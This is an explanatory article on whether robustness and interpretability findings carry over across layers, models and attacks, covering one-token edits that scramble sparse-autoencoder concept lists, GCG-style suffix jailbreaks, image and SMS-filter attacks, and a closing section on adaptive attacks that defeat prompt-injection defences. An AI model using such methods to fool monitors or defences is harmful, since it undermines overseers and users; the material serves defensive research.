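# How far findings on adversarial robustness and interpretability carry over to other layers, models and attacks

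## What it means for a finding to carry over

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of numerical steps that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers in two fields study how far people can rely on the result. Those who work on adversarial robustness look for inputs altered on purpose to make a network fail, and for defences against them. Those who work on interpretability try to explain what happens inside the network between input and output. Both groups depend on experiments, and for each experiment they fix in advance the model, the place inside it where they measure, the measuring tool, and usually no more than a few attacks. People tend to draw conclusions that go beyond these conditions.

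In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) present their main results for layer 30 of Gemma2-9B, an open language model from Google with 42 layers. They read that layer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that translates the model's internal numbers into a short list of active concepts. After they changed one token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one), only about 20 to 30 percent of the original concepts were still on the list. Would the same happen at layer 10, with another autoencoder for layer 30, or in another company's model? If a developer repaired the autoencoder against this kind of edit, would the repair also hold against a different kind?

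A finding carries over if it still holds in a setting other than the one where researchers first obtained it. To judge whether the one-token result carries over, readers need to know what a layer is, what an autoencoder measures and what counts as an attack.

### Layers and the tools for reading them

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

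$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own. Because layers only add, the vector at layer 30 is the numerical encoding of the input plus everything the first 30 layers added. Layer 31 starts from that vector, which gives some reason to expect a finding at layer 30 to hold at layer 31. There is much less reason to expect it to hold at layer 5, where 25 of those additions have not happened yet.

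A single entry of the vector rarely stands for a single concept. One explanation is superposition: the model stores more features, meaning internal counterparts of concepts, than the vector has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It is nevertheless the main motive for using an SAE, which rewrites the vector as a combination of a few entries from a much larger learned dictionary. In the notation of Li and colleagues:

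$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here h is the vector from the model. The encoder matrix W_enc maps it to a much longer vector, b_enc shifts that vector, and the activation function φ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. The entries of the resulting vector z are the latents. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) uses the few nonzero latents to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training brings ĥ closer to h and, in the standard version, penalizes the summed size of the latents so that few of them stay active. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

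The SAE setting consists of the layer, the width, L0, the activation function φ and the random seed. Width is the number of latents, about 131,000 in the Gemma2-9B example. A wider dictionary often divides a concept into finer ones. Barez and colleagues describe a "bank" latent that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Lowering it gives a shorter list of concepts but usually makes the reconstruction worse. φ determines how the SAE limits the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The random seed sets the numbers from which training starts. Two SAEs with the same design and training data but different seeds can end up with substantially different dictionaries, so a finding that a particular numbered latent fires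 on some text is about one dictionary.

With a probe, the researcher picks a property first, such as whether a prompt is harmful, then collects labelled examples and trains a small classifier to predict the property from h. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore it and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property. In the opening example, linear probes on the same model's activations still found the general topic of the prompt after the edit, so Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to the SAE's output, not to the language model.

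### Attacks and how researchers score them

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they know and what they want. In the one-token experiment, the attacker may replace or append a single token, knows all the model and SAE weights, and wants to change the list of active concepts. If any of these conditions changes, the result no longer shows whether an attack would succeed. For instance, an attacker who sees only the chatbot's replies cannot compute how each token affects a latent.

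An attack family is a group of attacks that change the input in similar ways. Small pixel changes to an image are one family and role-play prompts are another. Optimised-suffix attacks, a third family, use a computer search to find a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a prompt, pushes the model towards an output its developers tried to prevent. The string is often gibberish to a human reader. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. It uses the model's gradients to guide the search.

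The attack success rate (ASR), a common score in this literature, is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attack with a 5 percent chance of working on each try has about a 64 percent chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries, so its ASR is 5 percent if an attempt means one try and about 64 percent if it means 20.

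Robust accuracy, the usual score for classifiers, is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If S(x) is the set of altered versions of an input x that the threat model allows, f the classifier and y the correct label, then over n test inputs

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

An input counts as correct only if the classifier gets every allowed version of it right. Researchers can seldom check every version, so they run a particular attack and count the inputs the classifier still gets right. Because the attack may miss a version that would fool the classifier, the measured accuracy is at least as high as the true one, and often higher. It means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

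### Four directions

The smallest change of setting is a move to another layer of the same model. Barez and colleagues describe activations in early layers as close to the input and those in late layers as increasingly tied to the task, with the middle layers the most studied. But each layer needs its own SAE, so a researcher who moves from layer 30 to layer 20 also changes the dictionary. If the result changes, the cause may be the layer or the dictionary.

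Changing only the SAE setting avoids that. The researcher keeps the same model and layer and retrains the SAE with a different width, L0, activation function or seed, so any difference in the result comes from the SAE. Barez and colleagues note that few published comparisons between types of SAE have rigorously accounted for how much results vary from seed to seed. Unless a comparison does this, a difference between two types could come from their random initial weights.

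Carrying a finding over to another model is harder, partly because the second model may have nothing that corresponds to what was studied in the first. Latents in one model's dictionary have no fixed counterparts in another's, so when Li and colleagues tried their edits on a second model, they measured only the overall change in the list of concepts and did not follow individual latents. A different architecture can also lack the component that was studied. Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs, replace standard attention with a state that the model updates over time, so a finding about attention heads has no obvious equivalent in them. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each activation to a few of many small sub-networks. An intervention at one layer can change which sub-networks run at later layers, making it difficult to tell what caused the effect.

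There is little evidence in this direction. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, most of what researchers know about how types of SAE behave comes from two model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and nobody has established that it holds for others. This is probably partly a matter of convenience, since ready-made SAEs are free to download for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, while OpenAI's researchers trained theirs on GPT-4, whose weights are not public. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods in general mostly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists work on a broader range of models and model families among the field's open problems.

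Lastly, a finding may carry over to another attack. A defence may hold against a stronger attack from the family its developers considered but fail against a different family. It may also fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

Whether an attack transfers is a narrower question than whether a finding carries over. An attack transfers when it was made for one model and also works, unchanged, on another. Suppose a suffix optimised on model A does nothing to model B. The suffix has not transferred, but model B may still have the same weakness, and a fresh search on model B may find a suffix that works there. Low transfer is reassuring about attackers who have no access to model B, but a developer can infer very little from it about attackers who do.

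### Why a weakness is easier to show than robustness

One altered input on which a model fails is enough to show that the model has a weakness under the given threat model, no matter how the attacker found it or how many earlier attempts failed. A claim of robustness covers every member of S(x), for every input x, and S(x) grows very fast with the number of tokens the attacker can change. With a prompt of 15 tokens and a vocabulary of 250,000, there are 3.75 million ways to replace one token, which is few enough to check one by one, but more than six trillion ways to replace two. If the attacker can append any 20 tokens, the number of possible suffixes has over 100 digits. Mathematical proofs can establish robustness under some restricted threat models, but for the rest the evidence consists of searches that found no failures.

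A search for an attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The search may have been too short. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor and expect that more computation would give stronger attacks, so their success rates are better treated as lower bounds. It may also be that no input can change the target. Their attack consistently failed to switch on the least active latents, and they think this is probably because many of these are dead, meaning that nothing activates them.

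The search may also have covered the wrong kind of change. When the same researchers had another language model replace one word with a synonym, the swap never turned a selected latent on or off in any of the five SAEs they tried. In the main experiment, however, optimised one-token edits switched off about 90 percent of the latents selected for that test. The synonym test alone could have made individual latents seem stable. The two results are compatible because they concern different threat models, but only the second is relevant to a monitoring system that faces an adversary.

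Negative results in interpretability have the same problem. A team that looks for a mechanism of deception in a model and finds none has examined only some of the model's components, using a particular tool. Barez and colleagues recommend that the team name the part of the network it searched and claim only that it found no such mechanism there.

Despite this asymmetry, some claims of weakness need more than one success. One successful edit shows that a particular SAE, at a particular layer, is fragile. "SAEs are fragile" is a claim about all layers, settings and models, so it needs evidence from many of them, just as a claim of robustness needs evidence from many attacks. One success in another setting is enough to show that the weakness exists there too, but showing how common or severe it is across settings requires testing a sample of them.

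### Sign, size and mechanism

A finding can carry over in at least three ways. Its sign carries over if the effect goes in the same direction in the new setting, for example if the edit still disturbs the concepts or the defence still helps. Its size carries over if the effect is about as large, and its mechanism carries over if the same internal cause produces the effect.

The least demanding standard is that an effect keeps its sign, and many claims of generality show no more than that. Li and colleagues repeated their attacks at several depths of Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. The attacks worked at every depth tested, so they concluded that the attacks generalise across depth. But edits that only had to disrupt the original concepts became more effective in deeper layers, while edits that had to imitate the concepts of a chosen, unrelated text had a lower maximum effect there. A result from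 layer 30 alone would therefore be a poor predictor of attack strength at either end of the network.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring how far a result depends on such choices by subtracting the lowest value from the highest and dividing by the mean. If an attack had an ASR of 80 percent on a narrow SAE, 60 percent on a wider one and 40 percent on the widest, the measure would be (80 − 40)/60, or about 0.67. The attack works on all three, so the sign has carried over. A safety team that planned around the 80 percent would overestimate the ASR on the widest SAE by a factor of two. How much that error matters depends on the decision, since an ASR of either 40 or 80 percent would rule out a monitor that has to be nearly perfect.

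General knowledge is most likely to come from studying mechanisms, because a known cause lets researchers predict where a finding should stop holding. How far that knowledge carries over depends on how similar separately trained networks are inside. The survey distinguishes weak universality, in which models learn similar algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also converge. Attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak form. Support for the strong form comes mainly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak form holds, researchers may find the same kind of mechanism in a second model, but they will have to locate it again, and a direction or latent copied from the first model may not mean anything there.

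Agreement in sign and size does not establish a shared mechanism either, since two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Li and colleagues suggest that their depth pattern arises because deeper layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, but they call this one plausible explanation, and their experiment does not test it. A mechanism can be hard to identify even in the setting where it was first studied. Barez and colleagues describe an example from small networks trained on group operations, a kind of generalised arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that incorporated them. A failure to find the 2023 mechanism in a larger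 model could therefore have resulted from a flaw in the explanation rather than a difference between the models.

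## Classifiers trained against one perturbation and tested on others

Research on whether robustness to one attack carries over to another has the longest history in image classifiers. The usual defence for these models is adversarial training, which trains them on images altered by an attack. Developers must first choose which kinds of change the attack may make, and the resulting model is robust mainly to those kinds.

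### Perturbation sets and the training objective

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Let δ be the list of changes that an attacker makes to them. Three common perturbation sets limit δ in different ways:

$$L_\infty:\ \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad L_2:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon \qquad L_1:\ \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

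Under the L∞ limit, the attacker may change every number, but none by more than ε. Under the L1 limit, the sizes of the changes may add up to at most ε. Under the L2 limit, the Euclidean length of δ may be at most ε.

Each image in CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) sets the L∞ limit for these images at 4 and the L1 limit at 2,000. Changing every number by 4 stays within the L∞ limit, but the changes add up to 12,288, far over the L1 limit. Raising a single number from 0 to 255 stays within the L1 limit but exceeds the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so robustness within one does not guarantee robustness within the other.

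If S(x) is again the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

where ℓ is a loss that grows as the classifier f moves away from the correct label y. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of x, and training lowers the average of these worst cases. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near x, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, returns to the nearest point of S(x) if the step has left the set, and repeats.

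### A new search within the same set

A test attack can differ from the training attack in its search algorithm or in its perturbation set. A new algorithm searches the same altered images in a different way, so only a new perturbation set introduces kinds of change that training did not cover. Papers often describe both as generalisation to unseen attacks.

In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) appended ten learned vectors to the sequence of image patches in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, without changing its weights. They trained the vectors on 1,600 images so that the features of a PGD-attacked image came close to those of the clean one. Under a PGD attack on classification, the vectors raised the large model's accuracy from 0.3 to 62.9 percent. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several search methods, they raised it from 1.8 to 60.1 percent.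 Across the six models tested with both attacks, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 6.7 points below the PGD figure to 0.9 points above it.

The finding therefore carried over to other search algorithms, with an effect nearly as large. It provides no evidence about perturbations such as rotations or elastic distortions, and little about an informed attacker, because Pulfer and colleagues assumed that the ten vectors stay secret and computed every attack on the original model without them. They call these attacks white-box, but the figures measure how well attacks transfer from the undefended model to the defended one. They acknowledge that an attacker might train similar vectors and use them to build a better attack.

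Sometimes changing the attack algorithm is enough to overturn a robustness result. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with gradient-based L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. It appeared robust to all three when tested with gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy was only 52 percent against attacks that use no gradients.

They traced the failure to the first layer. In models trained on L∞ attacks, this layer learns to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attacker, who may raise each value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot raise them above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can cross it by changing a few pixels much more. But PGD searches by following the slope of the loss, which is zero below the threshold, so it misses harmful images that the L1 and L2 limits allow, a problem known as gradient masking.

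### From one set to another

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 classifiers, a standard convolutional design, on 100 classes of ImageNet photos. They used five kinds of perturbation: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic. The JPEG attack limits how much the frequency coefficients stored in the file can change, rather than how much the pixel values can. The elastic attack shifts each pixel's content a short way, in a smoothly varying direction, as if someone had stretched the picture. Each kind came in six or seven sizes, making 32 attacks in total, and the models trained on each attack were tested against all 32.

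Robustness to elastic distortion transferred poorly to other attacks. Training on large elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all other attacks. L2 training transferred better. Compared with L∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and somewhat higher accuracy against all other attacks.

Both conclusions depend on the range of attack sizes tested. An L∞ limit of 8 and an elastic limit of 2 aren't directly comparable, so a researcher who tests one size of each may end up comparing a weak attack with a strong one. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately choosing an unbalanced subset of their results, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full grid. To avoid the problem, they started each range at a size that barely lowers the accuracy of a model trained against it, and ended it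 where accuracy drops substantially or the images start to confuse people. They drew only conclusions that held regardless of how strength scales with size within the range.

The same group built this into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA. In Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, six attacks serve only for testing: L1, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). Developers may train on L∞ or L2. The score of a model M against an attack A is

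$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the accuracy of model M under attack A at six sizes, and ATA is the best accuracy that models trained against A reach at each size. A score of 100 means that M does as well over the whole range as if its developers had known the attack. The mUAR is the mean score over the six test attacks. The researchers trained 48 models, and these are the results for those trained only against L∞ attacks.

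| Largest change in L∞ training (of 255 steps) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L∞ training with a perturbation limit of up to 4 helps against attacks it never included, and the mUAR triples. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 adds another 17 points to the score against L∞ but lowers the mUAR by almost 5. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would pick the model trained at 16, which is worse on average against the other six attacks. L2 training reached an mUAR of 50.7 and improved the score against every test attack except fog, but models trained on the test attack itself score above 80, and often above 90.

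### Surviving each attack and surviving all of them

The mUAR is an average over attacks, so it does not measure how well a classifier does when the attacker can choose the attack for each input, which matters for security. Suppose that, of 100 inputs, a classifier gets 60 right under attack A and 55 right under attack B, for an average accuracy of 57.5 percent. If the attacker can choose between A and B for each input, the classifier gets between 15 and 55 right. It gets 55 right if every input that survives B also survives A. It gets 15 right if the 40 inputs that fail under A and the 45 that fail under B are all different, because 85 inputs then fail under one attack or the other. In general, if a and b of n inputs survive the two attacks, the number that survive both lies between max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b).

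Accuracy under the union of the attacks removes the ambiguity. It is robust accuracy with S(x) enlarged to the union of the perturbation sets. Tramèr and Boneh report both this measure and the average accuracy across attack types. One of their CIFAR10 models, trained on L∞ attacks, had 71.0 percent accuracy against those attacks. When they added small rotations and translations as a second type of attack, its average accuracy over the two types was 40.0 percent and its accuracy under their union was 8.7 percent. A similar MNIST model averaged 45.8 percent, but its accuracy under the union was 0.2 percent, so an attacker who can rotate the digits defeats it almost every time.

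They then trained models on several perturbation types at once. The "max" strategy finds an adversarial image of each type and trains on the one with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Both helped a great deal on CIFAR10. When the attacker could use either L∞ or L1 perturbations, accuracy was 16.4 percent after training on L∞ alone, 53.1 percent after training on L1 alone, and 61.1 percent with the max strategy. If the two kinds of robustness did not interfere, a single model could have reached 66.2 percent, the lower of the scores that the two single-type models got on the attacks they were trained against. In most of their experiments, models trained on several types had 5 to 10 points more error than a model trained and tested on only one.

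Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in one artificial task. Each input has a strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and d weak features, each with a small mean η in the label's direction and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98 percent of the time.

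An L∞ attacker who can move each value by 0.04 shifts this sum by 400, which reverses its sign, but hardly moves the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2. So a classifier has to rely on the strong feature to resist the L∞ attacker and on the weak features to resist the L1 attacker. No classifier for this task can get its average error over the two sets below one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Photographs are much more complicated, and the proof does not show that the conflict is equally severe for them, but it does offer a mechanism for the smaller conflict seen in the experiments.

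Even the union may leave out realistic attacks, such as rotating an image slightly and also adding a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split a budget between two perturbation types, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted L∞ change. This lowered the accuracy of the model trained on both types from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes made much less difference (61.1 to 58.0 percent), as their theory predicts for models that behave almost linearly close to each image.

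### Architecture and pre-training

These experiments trained a few network designs from scratch, except for the DINOv2 work, which started from a pretrained model. Developers today more often fine-tune a pretrained model, so the choice of model may affect how well robustness carries over. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 pretrained image models of 5 to 90 million parameters, two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 combinations. Every model was trained on L∞ perturbations, which changed each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255.

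The tests covered 23 perturbation types. Twelve came from AutoAttack, which ran four searches in each of the L∞, L2 and L1 sets. The other eleven were non-adversarial corruptions, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. Four of the 23 therefore stayed within the perturbation set used in training and tested at most a new search algorithm. The other 19 tested new kinds of change.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, came first on all six datasets, despite the growing interest in transformers. The best model overall was a large ConvNeXt pretrained on labelled images from a large version of ImageNet. Its accuracy averaged about 66 percent (a total of 19.79 out of 30) over the six datasets and five conditions: clean images, the three norms and the corruptions. On two of the datasets, the best model scored above 80 percent in every condition. Among the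 smallest models, hybrids of convolution and attention did best. The experiment covered models of up to 90 million parameters, and the ranking could change for larger transformers.

The best kind of pre-training depended on the compute available for fine-tuning. With 50 epochs (passes through the data) and all weights trainable, ordinary supervised pre-training worked best, and the best model with adversarial pre-training came ninth. With only five epochs, or when only the last layer was trained, adversarially pretrained models took the top three places. TRADES, a loss that penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, beat standard adversarial training for convolutional and hybrid models but made no difference on average for transformers.

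*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports how closely the models' rankings agree under different conditions. After full fine-tuning, the mean absolute rank correlation was 0.80 over all models, 0.85 for large models and 0.61 for small ones. By architecture, it was highest for hybrids, at 0.87, and lowest for convolutional networks, at 0.74. So a robustness ranking from one perturbation is a fair guide to the ranking on another, and a better one for large models. However, the mean uses absolute values, so a strong trade-off between two perturbations would raise it just as strong agreement would. The study's summary scores also don't count the images that survive every perturbation, so they don't show how these models would do against an attacker who can choose the perturbation.

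### Spam filters and look-alike characters

Attacks on text edit characters instead of pixels, and no L∞ limit separates small changes from large ones. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) grouped attacks by how they work and tested a spam filter for text messages on attacks left out of its training. The filter was a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model. They trained one version on only two attacks, which insert a visible letter into a word or an invisible character into the text, and another on all nine attacks in the study. The gap between the two versions measures how much performance the first lost because it wasn't trained on the other seven attacks.

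Five of those seven also make small visible edits, such as adding a space or swapping two letters, and their gaps were at most 2.3 points. The other two work at the level of character encoding. Reordering, which uses hidden control characters to change the direction in which text appears, left a gap of 4.0 points. Look-alike substitution, which replaces, for example, a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, left a gap of 19.8 points.

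| Held-out attack | No adversarial training (%) | Trained on two attacks (%) | Trained on all nine (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost fully within a class of attacks and much less between classes. The last row is a serious concern for anyone who runs a filter, since one in five disguised spam messages would get through. The figures are less clear as evidence about classes of attack. The filter already caught at least 94 percent of messages with visible edits before any adversarial training, which left little room for improvement or for a large gap. Training on two attacks closed about half of the difference between the untrained and the fully trained filter for added spaces, and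 about two thirds for both reordering and look-alike characters. Look-alike characters don't stand out on this measure, which accounts for the filter having started much further behind on them.

The results also have some smaller uncertainties. On the invisible-character attack, the filter trained on two attacks beat the one trained on all nine by 4.1 points, a difference as large as the gap for reordering. The paper also gives conflicting sources for the fully trained filter's adversarial examples, the training set in one place and the test set in another. If they came from the test set, that filter had an advantage, and the gaps are probably too large.

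The researchers sent altered messages between real phones to check whether the changes would reach the target, which most comparisons of attacks don't test. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control characters needed for reordering. Of the two encoding-level attacks in the held-out test, only the look-alike one is therefore a practical threat.

### Training on more perturbations, or on a perceptual distance

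If robustness extends only to perturbations close to those used in training, developers can try to train against more types. The gain in accuracy under the union on CIFAR10, from 16.4 to 61.1 percent, is a strong argument for doing so when they know which perturbations to expect. The main drawback is the extra compute. Fine-tuning against a ten-step attack already takes about ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. The strategies that Tramèr and Boneh tested need a separate attack for each perturbation type, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of types.

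Training on more types of perturbation does not reliably help against unseen attacks. On ImageNet-UA, joint training on L∞ and L2 used twice the compute of L2 training and raised the mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training on L∞ and elastic distortions never matched moderate elastic training against elastic attacks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 86.7 percent without it to 76.8 percent for the L2-trained model that scored 50.7. Some methods avoid this loss but improve robustness less. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the mUAR of a standard ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images.

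After a team trains a classifier on an attack, it cannot use that attack to test whether the robustness is general, so training on more perturbations also leaves fewer for testing. Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on the six ImageNet-UA attacks, because the mUAR would then no longer measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

Perceptual adversarial training trains a classifier on the worst-case images within a given LPIPS distance of the original, so perturbations don't have to be listed one by one. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and reported robustness to L∞, L2, recolouring and spatial attacks, none of which they had trained on. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS set contains a large part of those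 other sets, so much of this robustness is to a weaker attacker than the one used in training. They reserve the word "unforeseen" for a set of test perturbations that strictly contains the training set.

For that harder case they derive a condition under which robustness should carry over. Let h(x) be the features that the network passes to its final classifier, and define their variation over T as

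$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

The variation V(h, T) is how far apart an attacker using T can push the features of two altered versions of the same image. Dai and colleagues show that the expected loss under T, the unforeseen attack, exceeds the expected loss under S, the attack used in training, by at most V(h, T) times a constant. The constant depends on how steeply the loss and the final classifier respond to their inputs. Developers cannot compute V for an attack they do not know, but they can penalise the variation over S during training and hope that this also keeps it small over T. Adding such a penalty to perceptual training improved robust accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21 percent.

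The hope that robustness to one perturbation set will carry over to another depends on a link between the variation over the two sets, and that link can be very weak. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the L1 attack changes the sum of the weak features by at most 2, but an attacker who can also use L∞ changes can shift it by 400.

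## Language-model defences retested with adapted attacks

Developers of an image classifier can specify which altered images an attacker may use, but an attacker on a language model can usually write any text, and the possibilities are too many to list. Many developers have therefore tested their defences on prompts that worked against earlier models. These defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce something its developers want it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads for an honest user.

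### A fixed list and an attacker who responds

A static test uses attack texts that someone wrote without seeing how the defended system reacts. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the reaction and revises the text. For a defended system D and n scenarios, the two attack success rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[a_i \text{ succeeds on } D] \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a \in A_B(i,D)}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ succeeds on } D]$$

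Here a_i is the fixed text for scenario i, and A_B(i,D) is the set of texts that an attacker limited to B queries tries on D. A developer can adjust D until the static rate reaches zero, because the texts a_i stay the same. For the adaptive rate, any change to D also changes the texts the attacker tries.

The adaptive attacker also gets more tries, so a gap between the two rates can come from adapting to the defence, from the extra tries, or from both.

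A test described as adaptive may still be weak. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they used either fixed prompts or generic optimisers that weren't adapted to the defence.

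Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

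For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best from four kinds. Gradient-based search, used only against RPO, follows the model's gradients. In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model proposes texts, and training updates its weights to favour those that score well. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of texts and has a language model improve the promising ones, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth kind, people attacked the defences in a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

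Reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98 percent against RPO and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign had a reported ASR of 2 percent on the static attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. Evolutionary search raised the ASR to 96 percent. The other seven defences can be added to any model, and the team tested them on AgentDojo with several models. The table gives results for two, Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini still completed.

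| Defence | Gemini, static ASR (%) | Gemini, search ASR (%) | GPT-5 Mini, search ASR (%) | Gemini, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

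The study's most striking figures for prompting defences, from as low as 1 percent on static attacks to above 95 percent under search, come from a different model, MetaSecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model. Its attack success rate went from 1 to 99 percent with Spotlighting and from 4 to 99 percent with Prompt Sandwiching. But its static rate was only 5 percent with no added defence, so the prompts explain little of the low starting point. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static rate by only 2 points. GPT-5 Mini's static rate was zero with every defence and with none, so static attacks on that model alone could not show whether a defence worked.

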